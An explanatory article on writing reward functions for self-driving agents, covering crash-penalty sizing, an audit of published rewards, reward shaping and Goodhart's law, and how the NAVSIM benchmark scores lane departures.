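# Why driving rules are hard to write as rewards, and how this relates to Goodhart's law

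## What is a reward function, and how does it tell a car how to drive?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a formula called the reward function scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In driving, the software is called the driving agent, and it chooses a vehicle's steering and speed in a simulator or on the road. An engineer who wants the agent to avoid crashes, stay in lane and obey the law must first turn those goals into numbers or limits.

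At each moment the agent receives a description of its situation, the state: its own speed, the position of the lane, the cars nearby, the colour of the traffic light. It then picks an action, such as braking a little harder. The rule that links the two is the policy, usually a neural network. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a map from each state to a probability for every available action. After the action, the reward function produces one number, and the sum of those numbers over a whole drive is the return:

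> return = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. It uses an average because traffic is partly random, and a reckless policy can get lucky on a single drive. Many algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number just below 1.

A driving agent never sees the right action, only a score for the action it took, so it needs a great many attempts to learn. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child that the correct handlebar angle is seven degrees, and the child finds out by staying up or falling over. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained an agent by self-play, in which copies of one policy drove all the vehicles in the simulation. The agent chose among twelve combinations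 of forward and sideways push every 0.3 seconds. After each batch of driving, the algorithm compared how well things had gone after each action with its prediction, and made the actions that had gone better than predicted more probable. Training ran for 25 billion steps, or roughly 240 years of driving, and took one day on eight Nvidia chips.

The more common way to train a driving network is imitation learning. Engineers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the network until its output matches what the human did. This is attractive because nobody has to write down what good driving is, but small errors can build up when the network drives by itself. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that drifts slightly from the lane centre, reaches a position that the human recordings rarely cover, drifts further,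 and ends up off the road. It also describes closeness to the human path as a crude measure, since two paths can be equally far from the recorded one while one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking. Reinforcement learning addresses the drift by letting the agent learn from the consequences of its own errors, but it requires someone to write the reward formula.

Engineers wrote such formulas long before they trained networks on them. A hand-built planner generates candidate paths, gives each one a cost for coming close to obstacles, braking harshly and so on, and follows the one with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped, and Knox and colleagues treat the two design problems as equivalent. The planner computes its costs while the car is driving, whereas a trained policy normally computes no reward on the road. It maps states to actions, and the reward affects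 those actions only through what the network learned in training.

### A running example

Here is a simple reward function for a car:

> reward = kilometres of progress − 50 × crashes − 0.1 × seconds out of lane − 5 × red lights run

The weights are for illustration only. The first term gives one point for each kilometre along the route. Without it, the best policy would be to stay parked, since a parked car breaks no rules. The second term subtracts 50 points for a crash, whatever the car hit. The lane penalty grows with each second the car is out of its lane, so a long drift loses far more points than a brief one. The last term is a fixed penalty for each red light the car runs.

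Suppose one agent covers 12 kilometres in half an hour, spends 20 seconds out of lane and runs one red light. Its return is 12 − 2 − 5 = 5. Another covers 11 kilometres, spends 5 seconds out of lane and stops at every light, for a return of 10.5. Training would push the policy towards the second drive. The weights set the trade-offs, so running one red light cancels the reward for five kilometres and carries the same penalty as 50 seconds out of lane.

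Published rewards have the same shape with more terms. The one that Rowe and colleagues used also covers harsh acceleration, speeding, reversing, driving against the lane direction and dawdling. Its closest counterparts to the running example, at the setting they call the "careful driver", are these:

| Running example | Published counterpart |
|---|---|
| Progress | +1 on reaching the goal; up to 0.0025 per second for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s |
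| Crash | −3, and a further −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Out of lane | about −0.004 per second at one metre from the lane centre; −3 for leaving the drivable area |
| Red light | −1 |

A crash at 10 metres per second therefore subtracts as much reward as four arrivals add, and running one red light cancels the reward for one arrival. The simulator also stops a car immediately after a crash or a red-light violation, so the car loses any reward it could have received later.

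Changing the weights in a reward function can change how a car drives. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) varies them on purpose to produce a varied population of simulated drivers. Each driver gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses C × (1 + 0.1 × speed) for hitting another vehicle, with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. A collision at 10 metres per second cancels the reward from eight waypoints for a driver with C = 1, but from less than one for a driver with C = 0.1. The drivers share a single network, which receives the weights as an input. The paper reports that some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore them.

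### Penalties and constraints

All the rules in the running example are penalties, so breaking one can raise the car's return if it gains enough progress. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour loses 0.6 kilometres of progress, worth 0.6 points, by waiting one minute at a red light. If the penalty for running the light is 5 points, waiting gives the higher return. If the penalty is 0.5 points, and leaving aside the risk of a crash, the policy with the highest return runs every light that would delay the car by more than 50 seconds. An agent that learns to do this hasn't malfunctioned, because it has found the best policy for the penalties it was given.

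A constraint is a limit kept outside the reward sum. The problem becomes "maximise progress, subject to running no red lights", so saved time can never make up for a violation. Some constraints are easy to impose. For example, Rowe and colleagues' simulator clips acceleration and steering to what a vehicle can physically do. Strict constraints on traffic rules also prevent justified violations. An agent under a strict red-light constraint will not edge over the line to let an ambulance through unless somebody has written that exception.

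Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses something like a constraint in its cars. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself AI-based, so how well it works must depend on how reliably it recognises a violation. A constraint stops the agent from breaking a rule to gain reward elsewhere, but someone still has to define what counts as a violation and find a way to detect it.

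### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The true objective is what people want from a driving agent, whether or not anyone can write it down. According to Knox and colleagues, it includes progress, time, collisions, lawfulness, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. The stakeholders include passengers, manufacturers, cyclists, and regulators, and how much weight each should get may vary by region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function fits those interests. In their experience, designers tend to train an agent, look at what it does, and reconsider the reward function if they dislike the result.

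The formula used in training is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. The gap between the two is sometimes visible in a single definition, such as the speeding term in Rowe and colleagues' reward. This term compares the car's speed with a "speed limit" equal to the human driver's highest speed in the original recording, plus a margin. This is a workable stand-in, but if the human was speeding, the agent's limit is higher as a result.

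The lane term in the running example is a proxy of a kind known as reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that the designer expects to help. People care about arriving and not crashing for their own sake, whereas keeping to the lane is mostly a way of achieving those outcomes. Shaping is very tempting because the outcomes that matter often come late in a drive, which makes it hard for the algorithm to work out which of several thousand earlier actions deserves the credit. Standard textbooks advise against it and recommend that the reward measure what the designer wants to achieve rather than how the designer thinks the agent should go about it. Of the 19 publications on driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used shaping anyway.

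Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy in which Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The familiar wording came later, as did attempts to separate the law into distinct mechanisms.

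Knox and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to reward shaping by considering what an agent gives up to raise its score. Suppose fuel cost and collisions both belong to the true objective, with the right weights. An agent that accepts a small loss on one for a large gain on the other, such as burning more fuel to avoid a crash, has made a good trade. But suppose the reward also includes a bonus for something that merely tends to accompany good driving. An agent that gives up safety to collect more of the bonus has made a bad trade, even though its score goes up. Greater optimisation pressure, meaning a more thorough search for a high score, makes training more likely to find such bad trades.

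### Where driving rewards are in use

In 2025 and 2026 researchers use these formulas in three places, one of which is training from scratch in simulators. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the open-source driving system openpilot, distinguishes simulators that give the agent exact information about its surroundings from those that show it camera images of reconstructed real scenes. Training in either kind takes a large amount of simulated driving. Rowe and colleagues reduced this burden somewhat by training a small agent on exact information with the reward in the table, then training a much larger camera-based network to copy it. The larger network never optimised the reward directly, but it learned behaviour that the reward had shaped.

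Reward functions are also used to further train camera-based planners that have already learned from human recordings. In *SilentWAM* (2026), the planner proposes a path, and the training procedure makes variants by stretching that path slightly, lengthwise and sideways. A simulator scores each variant on whether it collides, whether it stays on the drivable area and how much progress it makes. Training then reinforces the variants that score above the group average. Any variant with a collision scores −1, however much progress it made. This penalty affects only the training signal and places no constraint on the finished planner, which can still collide. Another term keeps the planner close to the recorded human path. The choice of terms affects how well a planner drives. In *PerlAD* (2026), a planner trained on a distance reward alone did badly once its own actions affected what happened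 next. The best results came from combining that reward with rewards for avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and making progress.

The third use is scoring. Public benchmarks such as NAVSIM and the leaderboard of the CARLA simulator rank driving agents by rule-based formulas much like the running example. Yang and colleagues report that developers commonly use NAVSIM scores directly as the training reward. They note that such rewards are easy to compute and reproduce, but that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change was natural or a car gave way at the right moment. Also, when developers train and test an agent with the same formula, a higher score no longer provides an independent check on the driving.

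Companies with cars on public roads say much less about their reward functions. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo confirms that its software trains by reinforcement learning in simulation, "receiving rewards or penalties based on its actions", but gives no formula or weights. In its 2026 account, Waymo adds that a separate AI "Critic" looks at safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Tesla's April 2026 release notes, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage and, for small animals, "adding rewards for better proactive safety". The system still requires an attentive human driver. In its *Article 39* dashboard, a document for European regulators, Tesla describes a network that imitates good human driving and chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic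 optimization", but does not say what the optimisation maximises.

The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai has said more about the problem of defining a reward than about its solution. *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, on the company's blog, puts defining good driving first among the tasks of its training system and equates that definition with the reward function. Pony.ai's chief technology officer argues in KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate* that the reward cannot be a brittle checklist of handwritten rules and has to balance safety, efficiency, comfort and social coordination. At Amazon's Zoox, a job advertisement, *Manager, RL Algorithms & Decoder* (2026), mentions one team working on large-scale reinforcement learning and another called "Cost Planner", which suggests that the company uses both learned and hand-written objectives. Zoox has also published the framework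 it uses to judge whether its vehicles are safe enough to deploy. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that this framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions. The framework concerns the risk of the whole system, not the objective used to train the driving software.

Most of the evidence on driving rewards therefore comes from research papers that test agents in simulators and on benchmarks. These tests can show how an agent responds to a known formula, but not which formula a particular robotaxi was trained on. A robotaxi's crash or other mistake on the road is not by itself evidence of a bad reward, because the cause may equally lie in its sensors, its map or its prediction of what other drivers would do.

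## How large should the penalty for a crash be?

The running example subtracts 50 points for a crash and adds one point per kilometre, so a crash cancels 50 kilometres of progress. The penalty turns the rule "do not crash" into an exchange rate between crashes and distance. Its size determines how often an agent can crash and still score better than a car that stays parked.

If we ignore the lane and red-light terms and call the crash penalty P, completing a 10-kilometre trip returns 10 points, crashing halfway returns 5 − P, and staying parked returns 0. If the halfway crash is certain, staying parked returns more than driving only when P is above 5. With a penalty of 4, the agent gains a point by setting off and crashing.

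Crashes are rarely certain, so it is more useful to consider how often they happen. A car that crashes once every K kilometres earns K points and loses P for each crash, so driving and parking score the same when K equals P. With P = 100, an agent gains by driving if it crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. With the running example's penalty of 50 points, a commuter who drove 25 kilometres each way could crash once every working day and still break even. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres across the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, where driving is harder.

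The penalty also determines how much progress the agent will give up to avoid a small risk. Suppose overtaking a lorry carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. With P = 100, the expected penalty is 0.0001 points, equal to the reward for ten centimetres of progress. With P = 800,000, it is 0.8 points, and the agent would give up 800 metres of progress to avoid the risk.

### The audit of published rewards

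Knox and colleagues examined how heavily published reward functions penalise a crash. The 2023 journal version of their review covers 19 publications, including every article on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They say they chose ten of these arbitrarily for close study. They then wrote to the researchers for missing details, as only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discounting, time steps and stopping rules.

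Their first test compares a parked car with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison (in the tenth task a collision appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

Some of those seven had penalties that look large. CIRL, a driving agent from 2018, lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but ten times a second it also gained points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour. At 60 km/h, it earned back the 100 points in under a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route earned 16,900 points, compared with 0 for staying parked. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator gave one point per metre and, as Knox and colleagues transcribe it, subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which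 equals the reward for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

The second test finds the crash rate at which driving and parking tie. Let p be the probability of arriving safely that makes the two average returns equal:

> return(parked) = p × return(arrival) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

> kilometres per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Here p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. For the running example, the formula gives P kilometres, as above. In a published example from 2018, Isele and colleagues trained an agent to cross intersections with blocked views. It gained 1 point for arriving, lost 10 for a crash, and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues put the returns at 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing halfway and −1 for waiting until time ran out. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected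 return at p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the agent broke even at one crash every 110 metres, even though the crash penalty was ten times the arrival reward.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed about once per kilometre would score the same for driving as for parking. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16 or 17-year-old American driver by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. The policy would crash 2,000 times as often as that driver.

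These human comparisons suggest rough limits for the penalty. American law lets sober 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so the crash rate society will tolerate presumably lies between the rates of these two groups. The audit's figures imply about 2,000 kilometres per crash for the drunk teenager and about 75,000 for the sober one. A P in that range would be at least 40 times the 50 points in the running example. Another way to choose P is to price everything in money, as governments do when they set a value of a statistical life.

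The audit's returns depend on estimated speeds and trip lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used. One of the seven rewards that failed the first test came from a racing game, where nobody would expect real-world caution. Knox and colleagues expect the overall pattern to hold under different assumptions. That seems right, since even the strictest reward missed a very lenient standard by a factor of 2,000.

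### Newer rewards

The audit describes practice up to about 2021. The closest thing to a successor is *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, in which Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) examined the terms in later rewards but did not repeat the return calculations. They cite a dozen papers that subtract one fixed amount for any crash. Most of the papers they reviewed added safety, progress and the other terms together without giving safety priority. The only procedure they found for validating a reward function was the manual one from the audit.

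Newer rewards often vary the penalty with speed or with what the car hits, but the penalties are still small. The table applies the same calculation to three of these rewards, including one from *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). The calculation leaves out smaller terms such as lane keeping and assumes that a crash ends the trip.

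| Reward | Progress | Crash | Driving and parking tie at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | +1 on arrival, within 9 seconds | −0.75 | one crash every 11 seconds |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* | +25 on arrival | −10 with a vehicle, −15 with a pedestrian or cyclist | five vehicle crashes in seven trips |
| Sisask et al., highest crash setting | +0.25 per waypoint, about 5 seconds apart | −2 at 10 m/s | one crash every 40 seconds |

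Practice has changed little by this measure. In the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used, agents can keep driving after a collision. An agent that crashes once and then reaches its destination scores 0.25 points, more than it would get for staying put.

However, a break-even rate doesn't predict how an agent will drive. The agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained crashed about once every 30 minutes, roughly 1/160 of the rate in the table. An agent can avoid most crashes while losing little reward. Braking for one second delays the arrival reward, and discounting shrinks it by about a tenth of a point at most. A crash subtracts 0.75, so an agent facing a likely crash does better to brake. The low penalty matters more when the risk is small. On these numbers, if the chance of a crash is below about one in eight, braking for one second to remove it may lose the agent more reward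 than it saves.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) also gives each simulated driver a random crash weight. After 1.6 billion kilometres of training, its policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. Sisask et al. modelled their reward on this one but trained a smaller network on far less driving, and they report collision rates still too high for real roads. Two agents with similar rewards can thus have very different crash rates. In the Sisask simulations, raising the weight on leaving the road made agents leave it less often only until the weight reached about a quarter of its maximum. Further increases made no visible difference, perhaps because an agent has so little to gain by hitting the edge of the road.

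Designers can also check whether the penalty for a crash is too small before training starts. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward function as a small state machine and uses verification software to search for cases that break a stated requirement. One requirement is that other rewards can never outweigh a safety penalty, which in effect turns the penalty into a constraint. If the software finds a counterexample, the designer can see which situation caused it and correct the reward function.

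### Large penalties and cars that won't move

Low penalties allow many crashes, but the usual objection to setting P at 75,000 from the beginning is that the agent will learn to stay parked. A beginner crashes constantly. If it crashes every 200 metres, it gains by moving only while P is below 0.2. With P = 24,800, each kilometre would bring 124,000 points in penalties. Parking is the agent's best policy at that stage, but a parked agent gathers no experience and never becomes a better driver.

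This can happen with modest penalties too. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that an agent acting at random hits a road edge much more often than it reaches its goal, so most of its early feedback is negative. The training algorithm then lowers the probability of the actions that led to that feedback, such as accelerating. The agent may learn to stay still on the road, where it avoids penalties. They advise making the agent try enough different actions early on that it sometimes reaches the goal.

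Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can stop an agent from learning, but they don't think this justifies a low one. They propose choosing the penalty that suits real roads, starting training at a small fraction of it, and raising it to the full amount by the end of training as the agent improves. In the running example, driving scores higher than parking as long as P stays below the number of kilometres the agent currently drives per crash. P could start at a fraction of a point and reach the thousands as crashes become rarer. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Both are proposals, and the paper lists a practical demonstration as future work.

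A more common response is to add a reward for moving. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a collision penalty alone made the car too conservative, so the reward also includes a bonus for high speed. This gets the car moving, but it also makes the crash penalty smaller relative to the reward for progress. Some other terms reward staying still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists small bonuses for every time step without a collision, all of which a parked car would receive. Under an older reward that *CaRL* (2025) examines, an agent learned to wait at green lights, where it ran no risk of a collision.

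Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discourage dawdling by giving their agents a small penalty for each moment that passes, except while the vehicle is stationary. This exception made the agents more likely to wait at lights and intersections.

A robot that has finished training can also get stuck. In what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a robot moving among people stops because it rates every available path as too risky. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to cautious prediction. The robot forecasts where each person might go, and the forecasts are so uncertain that together they cover all the free space. Better forecasts are not enough to solve this, because people in a crowd make room for one another. A robot that treats them as obstacles on fixed paths cannot plan on a gap that would open if it edged forward. A car trying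 to merge into a dense queue has much the same difficulty.

According to *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), pedestrians quickly learn that they can push in front of a vehicle that always stops for them, and the vehicle may then yield to one person after another without making progress. The paper models the encounter as a game of chicken, in which each side chooses whether to yield and they collide if neither does.

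*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) surveys remedies for freezing in robots trained by reinforcement learning. One method predicts where pedestrians are about to hem the robot in and adjusts its speed to keep it out of that area. Another treats collision risk as a soft constraint that the robot can trade against progress, which encourages it to move more assertively in dense crowds. This makes the penalty for risk finite again. An agent with an unlimited crash penalty would have to refuse any movement that carried some chance of a collision, which includes nearly every movement on a public road.

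### What counts as a crash

So far we have treated all crashes alike, with a single penalty P. Simulators usually define a crash as contact. Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, record a collision when the rectangular outlines of two vehicles touch. Contact is easy to detect, but it doesn't show who caused the crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their agent on a benchmark made from Waymo recordings, where it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They reviewed all 187 and judged that the agent was at fault, and could have avoided the collision, in five. Other simulated traffic caused 55.6% of the collisions, for instance by swerving into the agent's car, and another 41.7% were already present when the scenario began. The team was judging its own agent, but the collisions present from the start are clearly not evidence of bad driving.

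One solution is to penalise only avoidable crashes. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning*, the car loses points for a crash only if it could have braked or changed lane and didn't. The agent is therefore not penalised for crashes it can learn nothing from. But someone has to define which crashes were avoidable, and if the definition excuses too many, the agent has no reason to drive defensively around other people's mistakes.

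Raising the penalty for a careful driver may do little to prevent crashes that a careless one causes, though. Sisask et al. found that 49% of collisions in their simulation involved a driver with a crash weight below 0.1, although only about a fifth of all pairs of vehicles would include such a driver. The other driver's weight made little difference.

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty also ignores severity, so a minor bump is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Many designers therefore scale the penalty with speed, but they disagree about how steeply. LeTS-Drive, the strictest reward in the audit, used 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5), with speed in metres per second. This makes the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s 67 times as large as for one at 1 m/s. Under the formula that Sisask et al. use, it is less than twice as large. Both formulas use the speed of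 the agent's own vehicle, so a car that pulls out, stops in front of a fast lorry and gets hit receives only the minimum penalty.

Other rewards vary the penalty by what the car hits. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is one and a half times the penalty for hitting a vehicle, and the same as the penalty for driving off the road. Abouelazm and colleagues found no industry standard that defines safe driving in a form a reward designer could use, so each research team chooses figures like these itself.

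A penalty for contact also does not cover near misses. A car that passes a cyclist with five centimetres to spare scores the same as one that leaves two metres. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a term for risk, such as one based on time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed course. The penalty starts when this time falls below a chosen threshold and grows as the time shrinks. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) tested such rewards in simulated traffic. At one traffic density, the collision rate was 42.5% with the simplest version and 35.5% with a fuller one. The complete risk-aware version performed best, but an agent with a collision rate anywhere near these is still a very poor driver.

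Finally, an agent can cause a crash without being in it. If it cuts across a lane and the two cars behind it collide with each other, it gets no crash penalty because its own outline touched nothing. To count such crashes, the simulator would have to work out what the other cars would have done if the agent had stayed in its lane.

### Missing and double-counted terms

Even a well-defined crash penalty can have the wrong effect if the reward function leaves out something else that matters, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. The running example has no term for time. If the drive has no time limit, an agent loses no reward by travelling at walking pace, and even a small crash penalty will favour doing so. A designer who wants the car to go faster should then add a term for time rather than lower P.

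Knox and colleagues compared their ten rewards with the eight parts of the true objective that they identify. They judged, subjectively by their own admission, that every reward lacked at least one part. The rewards most often included progress, time and collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues later counted nine papers whose rewards had no comfort term. Such a reward does not discourage harsh braking unless the braking affects another term.

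Counting something twice can be just as harmful. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which cover damage to the agent's own car. To use invented numbers, suppose that hitting a cyclist does 40 points of harm to the cyclist and 1 point of damage to the car, while hitting a wall does 30 points of damage to the car and hurts nobody. The correct totals are 41 and 30, so an agent that must hit one of them should hit the wall. If the reward counts the car's damage twice, the totals become 42 and 60, and the agent gets a smaller penalty for hitting the cyclist.

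Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, and counting each part once. The separate repair term has to stay because it also covers ordinary wear, so crash repairs should be counted there and left out of the collision penalty.

Such overlaps also make a reward hard to interpret. CIRL's reward subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle and another 100 for every tenth of a second in the oncoming lane. An agent that crashed head-on after one second in the oncoming lane therefore lost 1,100 points, while one that rear-ended a car in its own lane lost 100.

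## Why do good drivers break a "stay in lane" rule?

Staying in lane matters mostly because it helps prevent crashes and makes a car's movements easy to predict. Leaving the lane usually isn't bad in itself, as a crash is, and sometimes it serves those aims better. For example, a careful driver crosses the line to give a cyclist room or to get round a van that has stopped to unload.

The running example subtracts 0.1 points for every second out of lane and 50 points for a crash. Moving over for four seconds to pass a cyclist loses 0.4 points, so it raises the expected return only if it cuts the chance of a crash by more than 0.8 percentage points. If squeezing past without leaving the lane carried a 0.5% chance of hitting the cyclist, the agent would still do it.

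Lowering the lane penalty would let the car give the cyclist more room, but it would also discourage aimless drifting less. The penalty depends on how long the car is out of its lane, not why, so no single weight can discourage drifting and still allow the wide pass.

### Reward shaping and the best policy

Because the lane penalty is reward shaping, the agent trains on the sum of two rewards:

> training reward = true reward + shaping reward

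The true reward measures only the outcomes people want. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who sees only the faster learning may think the shaping was an improvement.

One form of shaping avoids this problem. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

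> shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is −0.1 for each metre between the car and the lane centre. A car that moves over two metres to pass a van loses 0.2 points as it pulls out and gains 0.2 as it returns, so the total is zero however long it spends beside the van.

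Over a whole drive, the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first state does not depend on the policy, and designers set the potential at the end of the drive to zero. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return, so it can't change which policy is best. The same cancellation works with discounting. The agent still gets immediate feedback when it drifts.

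The guarantee covers only the best policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it. A potential cannot make the car keep to its lane if doing so does not increase the true reward. If people value lane keeping for its own sake, the designer has to include it in the true reward and decide how much weight to give it.

The lane penalty in the running example does not have this form, because it keeps growing while the car is out of lane. In Knox and colleagues' audit of published driving rewards, 13 papers clearly used shaping. They rewarded cars for such things as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, or steering straight at all times. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers closely, and none separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

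Jaritz and colleagues trained an agent for a racing game with a reward for staying near the middle of the track. Fast drivers cut across the inside of a bend, but this agent always tried to stay in the centre, and its designers acknowledged that it did not find the best path as a result. Another paper in the audit used a reward that penalised lane changes. Knox and colleagues point out that this would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They inferred this from the formula and did not observe it.

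They also admit that deciding what counts as shaping is subjective when nobody has written down the true objective. Lane keeping is hard to classify, for example, because other drivers benefit directly from a car that stays where they expect it.

### How NAVSIM scores a lane departure

The best evidence on how good drivers treat lanes comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of trained drivers in real traffic. The software under test, the planner, receives sensor data from one recorded moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. In the original version, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes it, a simulator drives the car along that path while everybody else repeats what they did in the recording. The result is the PDM score, which papers usually multiply by 100:

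> PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the second version of the benchmark, which uses the extended score, or EPDMS:

> EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) ÷ 16

| Part | What it checks | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | The car causes no collision, with a softer penalty for hitting a static object | 0, ½, 1 |
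| DAC, drivable area | The whole car stays on the drivable area | 0, 1 |
| DDC, driving direction | The car does not drive the wrong way | 0, ½, 1 |
| TLC, traffic lights | The car obeys traffic lights | 0, 1 |
| EP, progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | No collision is close if everyone keeps their speed and heading | 0, 1 |
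| LK, lane keeping | The car is never more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for more than 2 seconds | 0, 1 |
| C and HC, comfort | The motion is smooth; HC also takes in the motion just before the plan | 0, 1 |
| EC, extended comfort | Successive plans do not differ sharply in acceleration or jerk | 0, 1 |

The reference planner, PDM-Closed, is a rule-based program that has the exact position of everything. *MORE* (2026) describes the planner's distance as a safe upper bound on progress. The lane test doesn't apply at intersections because the benchmark's lane centrelines may be unreliable there, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains. The original PDM score has no test for lane keeping or traffic lights, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists driving direction with a weight of zero.

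A zero in any of the multiplied parts makes the whole score zero, while a high score in one averaged part can offset a low score in another. In EPDMS, failing the lane test subtracts 2/16, or 0.125, from the average, the same as losing 40% of the progress score. Suppose one plan goes round a stopped van and covers the full reference distance, while another stays in its lane behind the van and covers 65% of that distance. If they are equal on everything else, the second plan scores higher.

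Cao and colleagues checked whether EPDMS scores agree with those from a longer, interactive simulation, and found a correlation of 0.89 across 83 planners. But they had to leave out lane keeping, traffic lights and extended comfort because the other simulator could not score them. The result is not evidence that the lane-keeping test picks out better drivers.

The second version also tests recovery. After the first four-second plan, the planner receives artificial camera views from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The learned planners in Cao and colleagues' comparison passed the lane test in most first-stage scenes, with average scores from 83.5 to 96.2, but their second-stage averages ranged from 40.8 to 60.4. Poor driving must explain some of the drop, but a gentle return to the lane can also fail, because a car that starts two metres off centre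 has only two seconds to get within half a metre of it.

### What expert drivers do

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, applied EPDMS to the human drives in the recordings. They reasoned that these drives should score close to 1 on every part if the formula matched expert judgement. The drives scored close to 1 on collisions, drivable area, driving direction and time to collision, but averaged 0.90 on lane keeping in the training scenes and 0.87 in the test scenes. Since each scene scores either 0 or 1 for lane keeping, trained drivers failed the lane test in 10 to 13% of scenes. Progress was also low, at 0.88 and 0.87.

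Song and colleagues often found sensible driving in the low-scoring scenes they looked at. In one, the driver moves slightly left to keep a safe distance from something at the side. EPDMS gives a higher score to an alternative path that stays within the half-metre limit but is needlessly slow.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from low-scoring human drives in the same benchmark. They treat such drives as bad behaviour for reinforcement learning to correct, and their examples include a driver in Singapore on the wrong side of the road and one in Las Vegas who turns left against a traffic light. In the scenes where the human's EPDMS was below 80 out of 100, their method raised the average lane-keeping score from 46.2 to 66.5. Both teams have convincing examples, so a low score may mean a mistake or a good reason for breaking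 the rule. Some of the corrected drives may therefore have been right to begin with, which makes the gain in lane keeping hard to interpret.

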